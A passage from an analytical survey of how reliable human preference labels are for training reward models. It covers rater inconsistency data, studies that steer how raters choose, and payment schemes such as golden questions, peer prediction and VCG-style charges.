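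Nobody in PluriHarms judged the same prompt twice, so its analysis tests sensitivity to wording. One researcher sorted seven pairs of similar prompts into three that made the same request in different words and four in which one request was worse. In the three equivalent pairs, the two scores differed by 15 points or less in 70.8% of 281 comparisons and by more than 30 in 16.7%. In the other four, raters scored the milder request more than 15 points above the worse one in 7.9% of 392 comparisons.

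The effect of wording depended on the subject. Only 5% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points between two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, but 24% did between two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One rater scored one version of the reactor request at 100 and the other at 0.

Ghafouri and colleagues treat these swings as evidence of constructed preferences, but some raters may have thought the two reactor prompts were different requests. One prompt mentions ignoring alarms and the other mentions maximising power output, and the average score also fell from 79.6 for the first to 64.7 for the second. The researchers acknowledge that others could dispute their judgments of equivalence.

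### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

To measure the consequences, Ghafouri and colleagues gave each rater an inconsistency ratio for each of a set of themes, such as privacy or self-harm:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance in random sets of the rater's scores}}$$

The random sets contain as many prompts as the theme. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts, which the researchers read as a sign of weak or missing preferences. Most raters averaged below 1.

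Raters with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than those with above-median ratios. The researchers also simulated a developer who asks five people about each prompt and takes the majority's view of whether it is harmful, with 50 points as the threshold. Drawing the five only from the more consistent half of raters, instead of from all raters, changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing them only from the less consistent half changed it on 11.

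In their summary, the researchers say that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points. Both figures probably overstate the effect. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves of the raters, so removing one half would move the overall mean by only about 6.6 points if both halves scored equally many prompts. The researchers don't show how they got 18.6% from the counts of 17 and 11. If the percentage combines the two, filtering out the inconsistent raters alone flipped about 11% of verdicts. They also don't report the result of dropping a random half of the raters, which would show how many verdicts change by chance.

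The ratio may not measure instability, because the prompts within a theme differ. Suppose two people score five prompts about computer security, ranging from a question about passwords to a request for working malware. One gives 90, 92, 95, 96 and 97, with a variance of about 7. The other gives 20, 40, 60, 80 and 95, with a variance of 724. If the variance in random sets is 800 for both, their ratios are about 0.01 and 0.9. The second person is classed as inconsistent, perhaps only because she distinguishes mild requests from dangerous ones. Her average is also 35 points lower, so finer distinctions could explain why "inconsistent" raters seem more lenient.

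Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, income, politics and other traits explained almost none of the differences in the ratio, so developers can't use these traits to screen out inconsistent raters in advance. They left open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency would improve a reward model.

### From scores to choices

Most of this evidence concerns scores for single items, whereas a pairwise label records a choice between two outputs. Suppose a rater scores two answers at 80 and 60 on Monday, and at 65 and 45 on Friday. Both scores fell by 15 points, enough to count as inconsistent, but the rater still prefers the same answer. If the scores are instead 62 and 58 on Monday, and 58 and 62 on Friday, neither change is large enough to count as inconsistent, yet the pairwise label flips. We therefore can't convert the rates from PRISM and PluriHarms into a share of unreliable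 pairwise labels. PluriHarms differs even more from reward modelling because its raters judged prompts rather than a model's answers.

Repeated comparisons are better evidence of whether a preference is stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters chose the same side 68% of the time after three days, only somewhat more often than the 50% expected by chance.

One reply is that raters choose more reliably when one output is clearly better. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many such comparisons probably reflect stable preferences. The Goldman Sachs questions and the conference site visitors who almost always rejected an off-topic answer both fit this. But in the standard setup, both outputs come from the same model, and many pairs are presumably much closer in quality than those examples.

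### A weak preference or none

Another reply is that some variation in a person's choices is normal. The Bradley-Terry model is a random-utility model, which means it assumes that the value a person places on an option is partly random. Under this assumption, a person who picks output A 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, and the score gap of about 1.1 measures it correctly.

Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences. Their objection is that the model can't distinguish a weak preference from a mixture of firm preferences and non-attitudes. The 68% figure illustrates this, because at least two explanations fit it exactly:

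- Raters have a firm preference on 36% of pairs and toss a coin on the rest, which gives 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68.
- Raters have a weak preference on every pair and pick the output they like better 80% of the time, which gives 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

Asking a third time wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, since both predict that raters choose the same side all three times on 52% of pairs. With a fourth round, the predictions are 44% and 41%. A developer would need many comparisons to detect such a small difference, and raters who remembered their earlier choices would spoil the test.

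For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether labels report a stable preference. If nobody has a preference between two outputs and everyone chooses at random, the fitted score gap is close to zero, which is correct. Non-attitudes do more harm when they dilute other people's real preferences, as labels from inattentive users do. Variation that depends on the wording of a question is worse, because it can push the scores in one direction and more labels won't average it out.

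Ghafouri and colleagues also consider whether a more elaborate noise model, such as one with separate parameters for each rater or item, could solve the problem. They reply that the four kinds of response need different treatment. A developer should discard a non-attitude but may be able to use a constructed preference if the wording stays fixed.

### Changing choices without changing what people want

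In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to change how people choose. Their paid raters compared pairs of short routes taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid map. Everyone first learned the same basic scoring: an ordinary move loses one point, a coin earns one, reaching the destination earns 50, and hitting a sheep loses 50.

People can apply this scoring in more than one way. Suppose one route makes three moves away from the destination and picks up two coins, while another makes three moves straight towards the destination and finds none. The first route has −1 points so far and the second has −3, so a rater who counts points prefers the first. A rater who asks how far each route falls short of the best possible play prefers the second, because the second wastes no moves. Researchers call counting points the partial return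 model of preference, and comparing with the best possible play the regret model.

In three studies, the researchers tried to steer raters towards one rule or the other. The first displayed each route's value under the rule, the second taught raters to calculate that value and apply it, and the third changed only the question raters were asked. In a follow-up to the second study, raters made their choices after the teaching in an unfamiliar game with different scoring. The table gives the share of choices that matched the intended rule.

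| What the researchers changed | Intended rule | Control group | Treated group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each route's value | Points so far | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displayed each route's value | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Taught the rule | Points so far | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Taught the rule | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Taught the rule, then switched games | Points so far | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Taught the rule, then switched games | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
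| Asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Points so far | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying values and teaching a rule clearly changed people's choices in the original game. Asking about immediate outcomes changed them by about ten points (p = 0.016), but asking about decision-making had no detectable effect. In another follow-up, the map had tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, and neither of two reworded questions significantly changed the share of choices that matched its intended rule.

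The control group in the wording study answered "Which path do you prefer?", which is almost the question ChatGPT asks its users. Their choices matched the regret rule about 70% of the time, so even when the question was neutral, most people judged the routes by more than the points displayed.

The later studies were small, with nine or ten people in each group. The significance tests treat several hundred choices from these few people as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The teaching study also excluded 19 of its 49 people, and the wording study excluded 33 of its 60, because they seemed inattentive or had misunderstood the task. The effect sizes may not carry over to language models, where raters usually judge a single answer and the two rules largely coincide. But the studies do show that people with the same information about what is valuable can give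 different labels depending on their training and the question.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this as a tool, because teaching raters the rule that an algorithm assumes they follow should make their labels easier to interpret. In most of the studies, the reward functions learned from such labels led to better play. An exception was the group who learned to count points in the original game. Their choices followed the rule much more closely than the control group's, but the resulting reward functions performed poorly, which the researchers attribute to a technical weakness of the partial return model.

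### What stronger incentives can and cannot buy

A truthful label benefits a rater only if one outcome is worth more to them than the other. If the rater has no preference between two outputs, increasing the label's influence still gives them no reason to choose one over the other.

Better incentives can make people read more carefully. The person who gave 47 points to an answer that only repeated the prompt would probably have noticed this if mistakes had carried a penalty. Carelessness may explain some of the other inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, but they give no separate figures for those people.

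Care has less effect when raters construct a preference while labeling. A rater who thinks hard about the Kanye West answer will see that it is both balanced and evasive, and must still decide which matters more. More thought may produce a firmer judgment, but it can still depend on what the instructions bring to mind. For the reactor prompts, a rater may also lack the knowledge to judge the danger, however carefully they read.

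If a developer pays raters for consistency, they can give consistent labels without preferring either output. A rater who always picks the longer output will give the same answer every time a pair is repeated, in either order, without forming an opinion about the content.

Consistent raters may also interpret the criteria differently from the developer. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can answer consistently and still disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their consistency tests can't detect such differences in interpretation. They recommend interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria and checking whether particular items work differently for different groups of people.

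In the delivery game, some raters consistently gave labels they didn't fully agree with. Raters taught to choose the route with more points so far followed that rule 75.5% of the time. But when asked how often they agreed that the route with more points was better, they averaged only 4.2 on a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). Raters taught the regret rule followed it equally often, but their average agreement was 6.3, a difference the choices alone don't show.

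The dishonest rater in Kleine Buening and colleagues' model applies the same false weights to every pair, and so could pass every test of consistency over time, wording and order. This rater would look more reliable than an honest person who is still making up their mind.

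## Payments and checks that reward truthful labels

A flat fee pays the same for careful and careless labels. To encourage care, a developer can make part of the pay depend on the labels a rater gives, but the developer seldom knows which label is right. Researchers have proposed comparing a rater's labels with answers the developer already trusts, with the rater's own earlier labels, or with other raters' labels. They have also proposed charging groups for their influence on a shared model.

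### A bonus for passing a test

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats labelling as a principal-agent problem, in which one party pays another for work it can't observe. A company offers a contract, and the annotator then decides how attentive to be. The company sees only whether each of *n* checked labels passes or fails.

Suppose the company hides 20 comparisons with obvious answers among the ordinary ones and pays the annotator a $20 bonus for getting at least 17 of them right. A careful judgment is always correct on these pairs, and a coin toss is correct half the time. Judging a share *η* of all pairs carefully takes the annotator effort worth 10*η*² dollars, so each additional careful judgment takes more effort than the last.

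| Share judged carefully | Chance of the bonus | Expected bonus | Cost of effort | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | $0.03 | $0.00 | $0.03 |
| 50% | 22.5% | $4.50 | $2.50 | $2.00 |
| 70% | 64.8% | $12.95 | $4.90 | $8.05 |
| 87% | 96.3% | $19.25 | $7.57 | $11.68 |
| 100% | 100% | $20.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |

An annotator who cared only about money and effort would choose every label at random without the bonus, but her best choice with it is to judge about 87% of the pairs carefully.

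If the company adds checks without raising the pass mark, luck matters less, so the annotator can safely work closer to the pass mark. With 80 such comparisons hidden and the pass mark still at 85%, her best choice drops to about 83%, and she still gets the bonus 98% of the time. With a very large number of checks, it would approach 70%, the level at which she answers exactly 85% correctly. The company therefore has to raise the pass mark as it adds checks.

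Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. Because annotators adjust their effort to the test, the chance of wrongly failing a good annotator shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of checks. If their effort were fixed, it would shrink exponentially with *n*.

Wrongful failures cost the company money because most people dislike risk, so annotators who might lose the bonus through bad luck will want higher pay to accept the job. *How Humans Help LLMs* measures this loss against an ideal in which the company can see the annotator's effort directly. With a bonus, the loss shrinks as 1/√(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of checks. With a linear contract, which pays in proportion to the share of checks passed, it shrinks as 1/*n*, and no other contract has a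 faster rate. Going from 25 checks to 100 would cut the loss to a quarter under the linear contract, but only to about 42% under the bonus. For annotators who don't mind risk, there is no loss, and in theory a single check is enough.

### Checking against an expert or against the same rater

Most comparisons have no obvious answer, so a company may ask an expert to judge some of the same pairs. On close pairs, agreement with the expert is only weak evidence of an annotator's care. Suppose careful people, including the expert, choose the first output 70% of the time. A careful annotator then agrees with the expert on 58% of such pairs (0.7² + 0.3²), and one who tosses a coin agrees on 50%.

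Liu and colleagues calculated how many checks a company would need to tell an attentive annotator from a less attentive one, assuming it used the best possible test and knew the true preference rate for every pair. On three of four preference datasets, the company would need between 100 and 500 checks to reduce the risk of error to a reasonable level. On the fourth, where most preferences were clear, it would need far fewer. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, an expert would have to redo a few hundred of them every week, which would defeat much of the purpose of hiring the annotator.

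Their alternative is to show the annotator some pairs twice and count how often the two labels match. If *δ* is the chance that even a careful judgment comes down to a coin toss the second time, the labels match with probability

$$P(\text{match}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

With *δ* at 0.1, a fully attentive annotator matches on 95% of repeats and an inattentive one on 50%. At an attentiveness of 0.9, each repeat gives the company about as much information as 90 of the expert checks in the example above. The method also doesn't penalise annotators for disagreeing with the expert's taste.

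The advantage of repeats over expert checks depends on careful annotators giving the same label when they see a pair again. In simulations of the contracts, Liu and colleagues set *δ* at 0.02, so fully attentive annotators matched their earlier labels on 99% of repeats. The ten raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* matched on 68% after three days. Even if all ten were fully attentive, *δ* would be 0.64, and a repeat would be worth between five and six expert checks instead of 90.

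The formula also assumes that inattentive people choose at random, but an annotator who always picks the longer output matches on every repeat. Under a contract that pays 80 cents for each percentage point of repeats that match, she earns $80. With *δ* at 0.1, an annotator with attentiveness of 0.9 matches on 90.5% and earns $72.40. A company that uses repeats therefore also needs checks that an annotator following a simple rule would fail.

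### Questions with known answers

Golden questions are comparisons whose answers the company already knows. The theory in the paper on golden questions suggests using ones that nearly all careful readers would agree on and that annotators cannot tell from ordinary questions. Annotators who could spot them could save their attention for the questions that affect their pay. The paper recommends using a few dozen to a hundred golden questions.

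Liu and colleagues find such questions by running an existing reward model over the unlabelled pairs and keeping those where its prediction of the better output is most confident. For the tenth of pairs with the most confident predictions, the predictions matched the recorded labels more than 90% of the time on most of the six preference datasets they examined. They suggest that experts then filter the candidates.

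In one experiment, 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for online research, each compared nine pairs of responses and were asked which response in each pair was safer. Two of the nine pairs were golden questions, and anyone who answered both correctly received a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, the golden questions were ordinary pairs with a very clear answer. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an extra line telling them which response to select.

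| Type of check | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, passed both checks | Accuracy, missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Explicit instructions | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

People who passed the checks did better on the rest of the task, and the gap was larger for the hidden questions. We would expect this if some people notice an explicit instruction but otherwise skim. With so few people and only seven pairs each, though, the four-point difference between the gaps could easily be chance.

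Liu and colleagues suggest that the hidden questions influenced people's behavior more strongly. The comparison can't establish this, because careful people are more likely both to pass the checks and to do well elsewhere. Both groups were also offered the same bonus, so testing whether it made anyone more careful would have required a third group with no bonus, or with a bonus that didn't depend on their answers.

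The two requirements also conflict. A pair whose label a reward model predicts with near certainty is unlike the close pairs that make up much of a preference dataset, so an annotator may pass every golden question and still skim the pairs that need careful reading. Choosing the questions with a reward model also risks rewarding annotators for agreeing with that model's mistakes, which is one reason to have experts filter the questions.

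The Prolific task asked about safety, so the researchers could reasonably treat some answers as wrong. If it had asked which response people preferred, Coyne's objection to such tests would apply.

### Paying for agreement with other raters

Peer prediction pays raters according to how their answers relate to those of other raters, so the developer doesn't need to know the correct answers. The aim is to make truth-telling an equilibrium, which is weaker than strategyproofness because it only ensures that no rater can gain by lying if the others are truthful.

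The obvious rule, paying two raters whenever they agree, encourages them to report the more common answer too often, as Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) explain in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*. Suppose Alice and Bob compare the same pairs of outputs, each with a longer and a shorter output. After careful reading, each rater prefers the longer output in 80% of pairs. Both prefer the longer one in 68% of pairs and the shorter one in 8%.

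If Alice and Bob both label truthfully, they agree on 76% of pairs. But when Alice prefers the shorter output, Bob prefers the longer one 60% of the time, so she is more likely to match him by choosing the longer one. If she always picks the longer output, she agrees with him on 80% of pairs and doesn't have to read anything.

Other rules correct for how common each answer is:

- Correlated agreement gives Alice a point when she and Bob agree on the same pair, and takes a point away when her answer to that pair matches Bob's answer to a different pair.
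- The peer truth serum pays more for agreeing on a rare answer. If raters give an answer with frequency *R*, agreement on it pays 1/*R*, which is 1.25 for the longer output and 5 for the shorter one.
- Enforced agreement, which Zhang and colleagues introduce, fixes in advance how many answers of each kind will count, for example 80 longer and 20 shorter out of 100. If Alice reports 90 longer ones, the system flips ten of them at random before it scores her by plain agreement.

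The table gives Alice's average score per pair when Bob is truthful.

| Rule | Alice is truthful | Always picks the longer | Always picks the shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Correlated agreement | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Peer truth serum | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Enforced agreement | about 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Under the last three rules, Alice does best by reporting what she thinks, although nobody tells her or the developer which output is better.

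### When pay is not proportional to the score

These averages reflect Alice's incentives only if her pay rises in proportion to her score, but companies often prefer to pay a bonus for scores above a cutoff. Suppose the company uses the peer truth serum on one pair and pays a bonus only for the top score of 5, which Alice gets when both she and Bob pick the shorter output. This happens 8% of the time if she is truthful and 20% of the time if she always picks the shorter output. The bonus therefore gives her a reason to lie, even though lying lowers her average score.

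Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard called stochastically dominant truthfulness. When the other raters are truthful, a truthful rater's score must be at least as likely to reach any given cutoff as it would be under any other strategy. Truthful labeling is then the best strategy under any payment that rises with the score, and for any rater who prefers a higher score to a lower one.

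A developer can meet this standard by using each score to set a rater's chance of winning a lottery. In the example, an average score of 1.25 out of 5 gives a 25% chance of winning, while always picking one side gives a 20% chance. But the lottery adds a lot of luck, so a rater's pay depends less clearly on how carefully she worked. The developer can partly restore that link by splitting the pairs into groups, holding a lottery for each group and averaging the results.

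Enforced agreement meets the standard without a lottery, because a rater can no longer change how often each answer counts. The proof requires two possible answers and raters whose opinions are positively correlated. Pairwise labels meet the first condition, but a "tie" button would add a third answer, and the guarantee would fail.

In a simulation, 50 raters each answered 50 questions, and those with scores in the top quarter received a bonus. Enforced agreement needed the smallest budget to produce a given level of effort. Zhang and colleagues based the correlations between raters on existing labels for chemical compounds, so we can't learn from the simulation how well real people would understand such a rule or how strongly they agree about language model outputs.

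### What the other raters can see

The theory assumes that Alice can base her answer only on her considered opinion. But a person comparing two outputs can also see which one is longer, and this can undermine the incentive to answer truthfully.

Suppose the developer records whether Alice picked the left or the right output and puts the longer one on a random side. Raters pick each side half the time, so correlated agreement subtracts 0.50 on average. Alice scores 0.76 − 0.50 = 0.26 if she is truthful and 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 if she always picks the longer output. If Bob also always picks the longer output, they both score 0.50. Recording the answers as "longer" and "shorter" removes this advantage, as in the table, but only for length. Raters could instead pick the output with headings or a more confident tone, and the developer would have to know about every such feature in advance.

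On questions of taste, paying raters for agreement can lead those with unusual preferences to report what they expect others to prefer. If Alice likes terse answers and most other raters don't, her honest labels may agree with those of another rater, Bob, less often than chance would predict. She would then earn more by reporting what she expects him to like. Payment by agreement works best for judgments that careful people broadly share, such as which answer contains an error.

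Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, designed a peer agreement scheme specifically for pairwise labels. Their model lets raters choose both how hard to work and whether to report what they find, and otherwise makes the same assumptions as reward modelling. They call the scheme Acyclic Peer Agreement and set out three properties it should have:

- Uninformed equilibrium incompatibility, which, as the name suggests, concerns situations where raters settle on answering without looking.
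- *ω*-Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility, a version of the requirement that truth is a rater's best response to truthful peers.
- Effort competitiveness, which concerns how hard raters work.

In their 2025 abstract, Manyika and colleagues said they "hope to prove" that the scheme can satisfy all three properties, so they had not yet proved any of them. The first would matter most for the example above, because it should rule out two raters both picking the longer output.

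### Charging groups for their influence

A rater who wants to steer the model has little reason to care about a small bonus. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, propose charging such participants according to how much their influence reduces the model's value to everyone else. They consider several groups that share one model, such as the departments of a company or hospitals with different specialities. Each group reports its size and a complete reward model, and the provider trains a language model to maximise the groups' total value, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

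Without charges, almost any group can gain by misreporting. Suppose three departments must share one of three models, which they value as follows, in thousands of dollars. The example leaves out the penalty.

| | Cautious | Balanced | Lively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Sales | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Support | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 15 | 10 |

If all three departments report honestly, the provider trains the balanced model. If Legal claims that the balanced model is worth only 1 to it, the total for that model falls to 10 and the provider trains the cautious one instead. Legal gains 3, and the other two departments together lose 7.

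Each group pays the most the others could have had without it, minus what they get with it. Without Legal, Sales and Support would choose the lively model, worth 10 to them. If Legal is honest, the balanced model is chosen and they get 9, so Legal pays 1 and is left with 5. Legal would be worse off lying to get the cautious model, because the others would get only 2, so it would pay 8 and be left with 1.

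This is a version of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment, the standard way to get people to report their values honestly when a collective decision can involve money. Sun and colleagues prove that under it, each group does best by reporting truthfully, whatever the others report, and that no honest group ends up worse off than if it had received and paid nothing. It also produces the best model for the groups as a whole. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a strategyproof method must give up most of the possible value in the worst case, but their proof is about methods that don't charge anyone, so it doesn't apply here.

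Calculating the exact charges means training the model again without each group, so ten groups require ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The provider can use intermediate versions of the model saved during the main run, which requires no extra training but no longer strictly guarantees that truthful labeling is best for each group. Or it can stop the extra runs early, which keeps the guarantee but can make a charge negative, so that the provider has to pay the group.

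They tested the scheme in simulations with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. In one simulation, one group valued harmless answers and the other valued humour. A group that overstated its size or exaggerated its disagreement with the other group got a model it liked better. After the charges were subtracted, however, reporting truthfully gave the group the highest net value in every case. The groups were reward models rather than people, and the provider chose from a limited set of blended models to save computing.

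The scheme suits a few organisations that are already paying for a shared model. It requires a contract, a bill, and a monetary value that the group can assign to each outcome. Pairwise labels don't provide these values.

### Answers tied to someone else's money

In *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences*, Zawojska and Krawczyk (2026) tested payment in a valuation survey. Residents of Warsaw said how much extra tax they would pay each year for solar panels in public places. The programme was hypothetical, so the researchers couldn't rely on people believing their answers would affect it.

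The researchers used choice-matching, a method that Jakša Cvitanić and others proposed in 2019. Every participant first divided 1,000 zlotys (about €220) between themselves and a foundation that plants forests. The researchers later drew a few people at random and carried out their divisions. In the choice-matching group, they drew three more people and replaced each one's division with the average division of others who had named similar values for the solar panels.

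Suppose a woman cares little about the environment and would give the foundation 100 zlotys. If she names a high value for the solar panels to look good, the researchers will match her with people who may give 600 on average. If they draw her, she gives up 500 zlotys more than she wanted to. With three draws from about 100 people, her expected loss is about 15 zlotys. If she names her true value, the researchers will match her with people who probably share her view of the forest too.

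This works only if people who value the solar panels similarly also divide the money similarly. Zawojska and Krawczyk argue that this is likely, because both questions concern the environment. They cite a positive correlation between the two answers as suggestive evidence, but acknowledge that a correlation is not quite the condition the theory requires.

The 100 people in the choice-matching group gave significantly higher values for the solar panels than the 95 who answered an ordinary survey question. This is evidence that the procedure changed people's answers, but we would expect it to lower the values if unpaid respondents mainly exaggerate.

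It is weaker evidence that the new answers were more truthful, because nobody knows what the panels were worth to these people. In an ordinary survey, a person who expects to pay whatever amount she names has a reason to understate it, and removing that reason would raise the average. But the procedure also gave people more to read, including two examples of why lying wouldn't benefit them, and it explicitly linked the solar panels to their gift to the forest. The median completion time was 8.6 minutes, compared with 6.0 for the ordinary survey, and only 58% said they definitely understood the instructions, compared with 81%. A third group with the same text and examples but no money at stake would help separate these explanations.

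For pairwise labels, the chosen output would replace the stated value. Many people would have to compare the same two outputs, and those who chose differently would also have to give different answers to a second question with money at stake. This is plausible when the outputs are two answers about rent control, but hard to imagine when they are two versions of a recipe.

### Effort, honesty or conformity

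To compare what each kind of pay achieves, suppose an annotator labels 1,000 pairs honestly except for five about a local election, where she always picks the answer that favours her candidate.

Golden questions wouldn't catch her, because they need answers that nearly everyone accepts and so don't cover subjects like this one. Repeated pairs wouldn't catch her either, as long as she tells the same lie twice. Each lie lowers her chance of agreeing with a peer on that pair from, say, 76% to 24%. Five lies lower her overall agreement by 0.26 percentage points, which costs her 21 cents under a contract that pays 80 cents per point.

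Checks against known answers and repeated items can therefore encourage effort, but they give almost no protection against a few deliberate lies. Peer prediction penalizes lying, but it equally penalizes an honest opinion that few others share. Only the charges that Sun and colleagues propose increase with the harm a participant's influence does to others, and nobody has proposed charging individual raters this way.

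### Raters who answer about their own prompts

Most of these schemes can't be used with product users, because each user writes a private prompt that nobody else is likely to repeat. Payment alone would probably make their labels worse. If a company paid five cents per comparison without checking the answers, a user who clicked every three seconds would earn $60 an hour.

To add a golden question, the company would have to show users answers to a prompt they didn't write, or deliberately give them a bad answer to their own. The conference site in *RSI Arena* similarly showed off-topic answers, but a customer who needs help has less patience for them. The company would also learn little about each person, because a user who answers three golden questions a year at random gets all three right one time in eight.

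Repeating a comparison would interrupt a user who has already moved on. She would remember her choice if the repeat came soon, and her needs might have changed if it came months later. Peer prediction would mean showing her prompt to a stranger, which raises privacy concerns, and the stranger wouldn't know which answer solved her problem. The company could compare her choice with those of people who asked something similar, but two people who want help with a cover letter may want quite different letters.

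A company could instead invite some of its users to a separate, paid session where they all judge the same prompts. It could then use golden questions, repeats and peer prediction. But those users would be working as annotators, and the company would no longer learn from their labels which answers helped them with their own questions.
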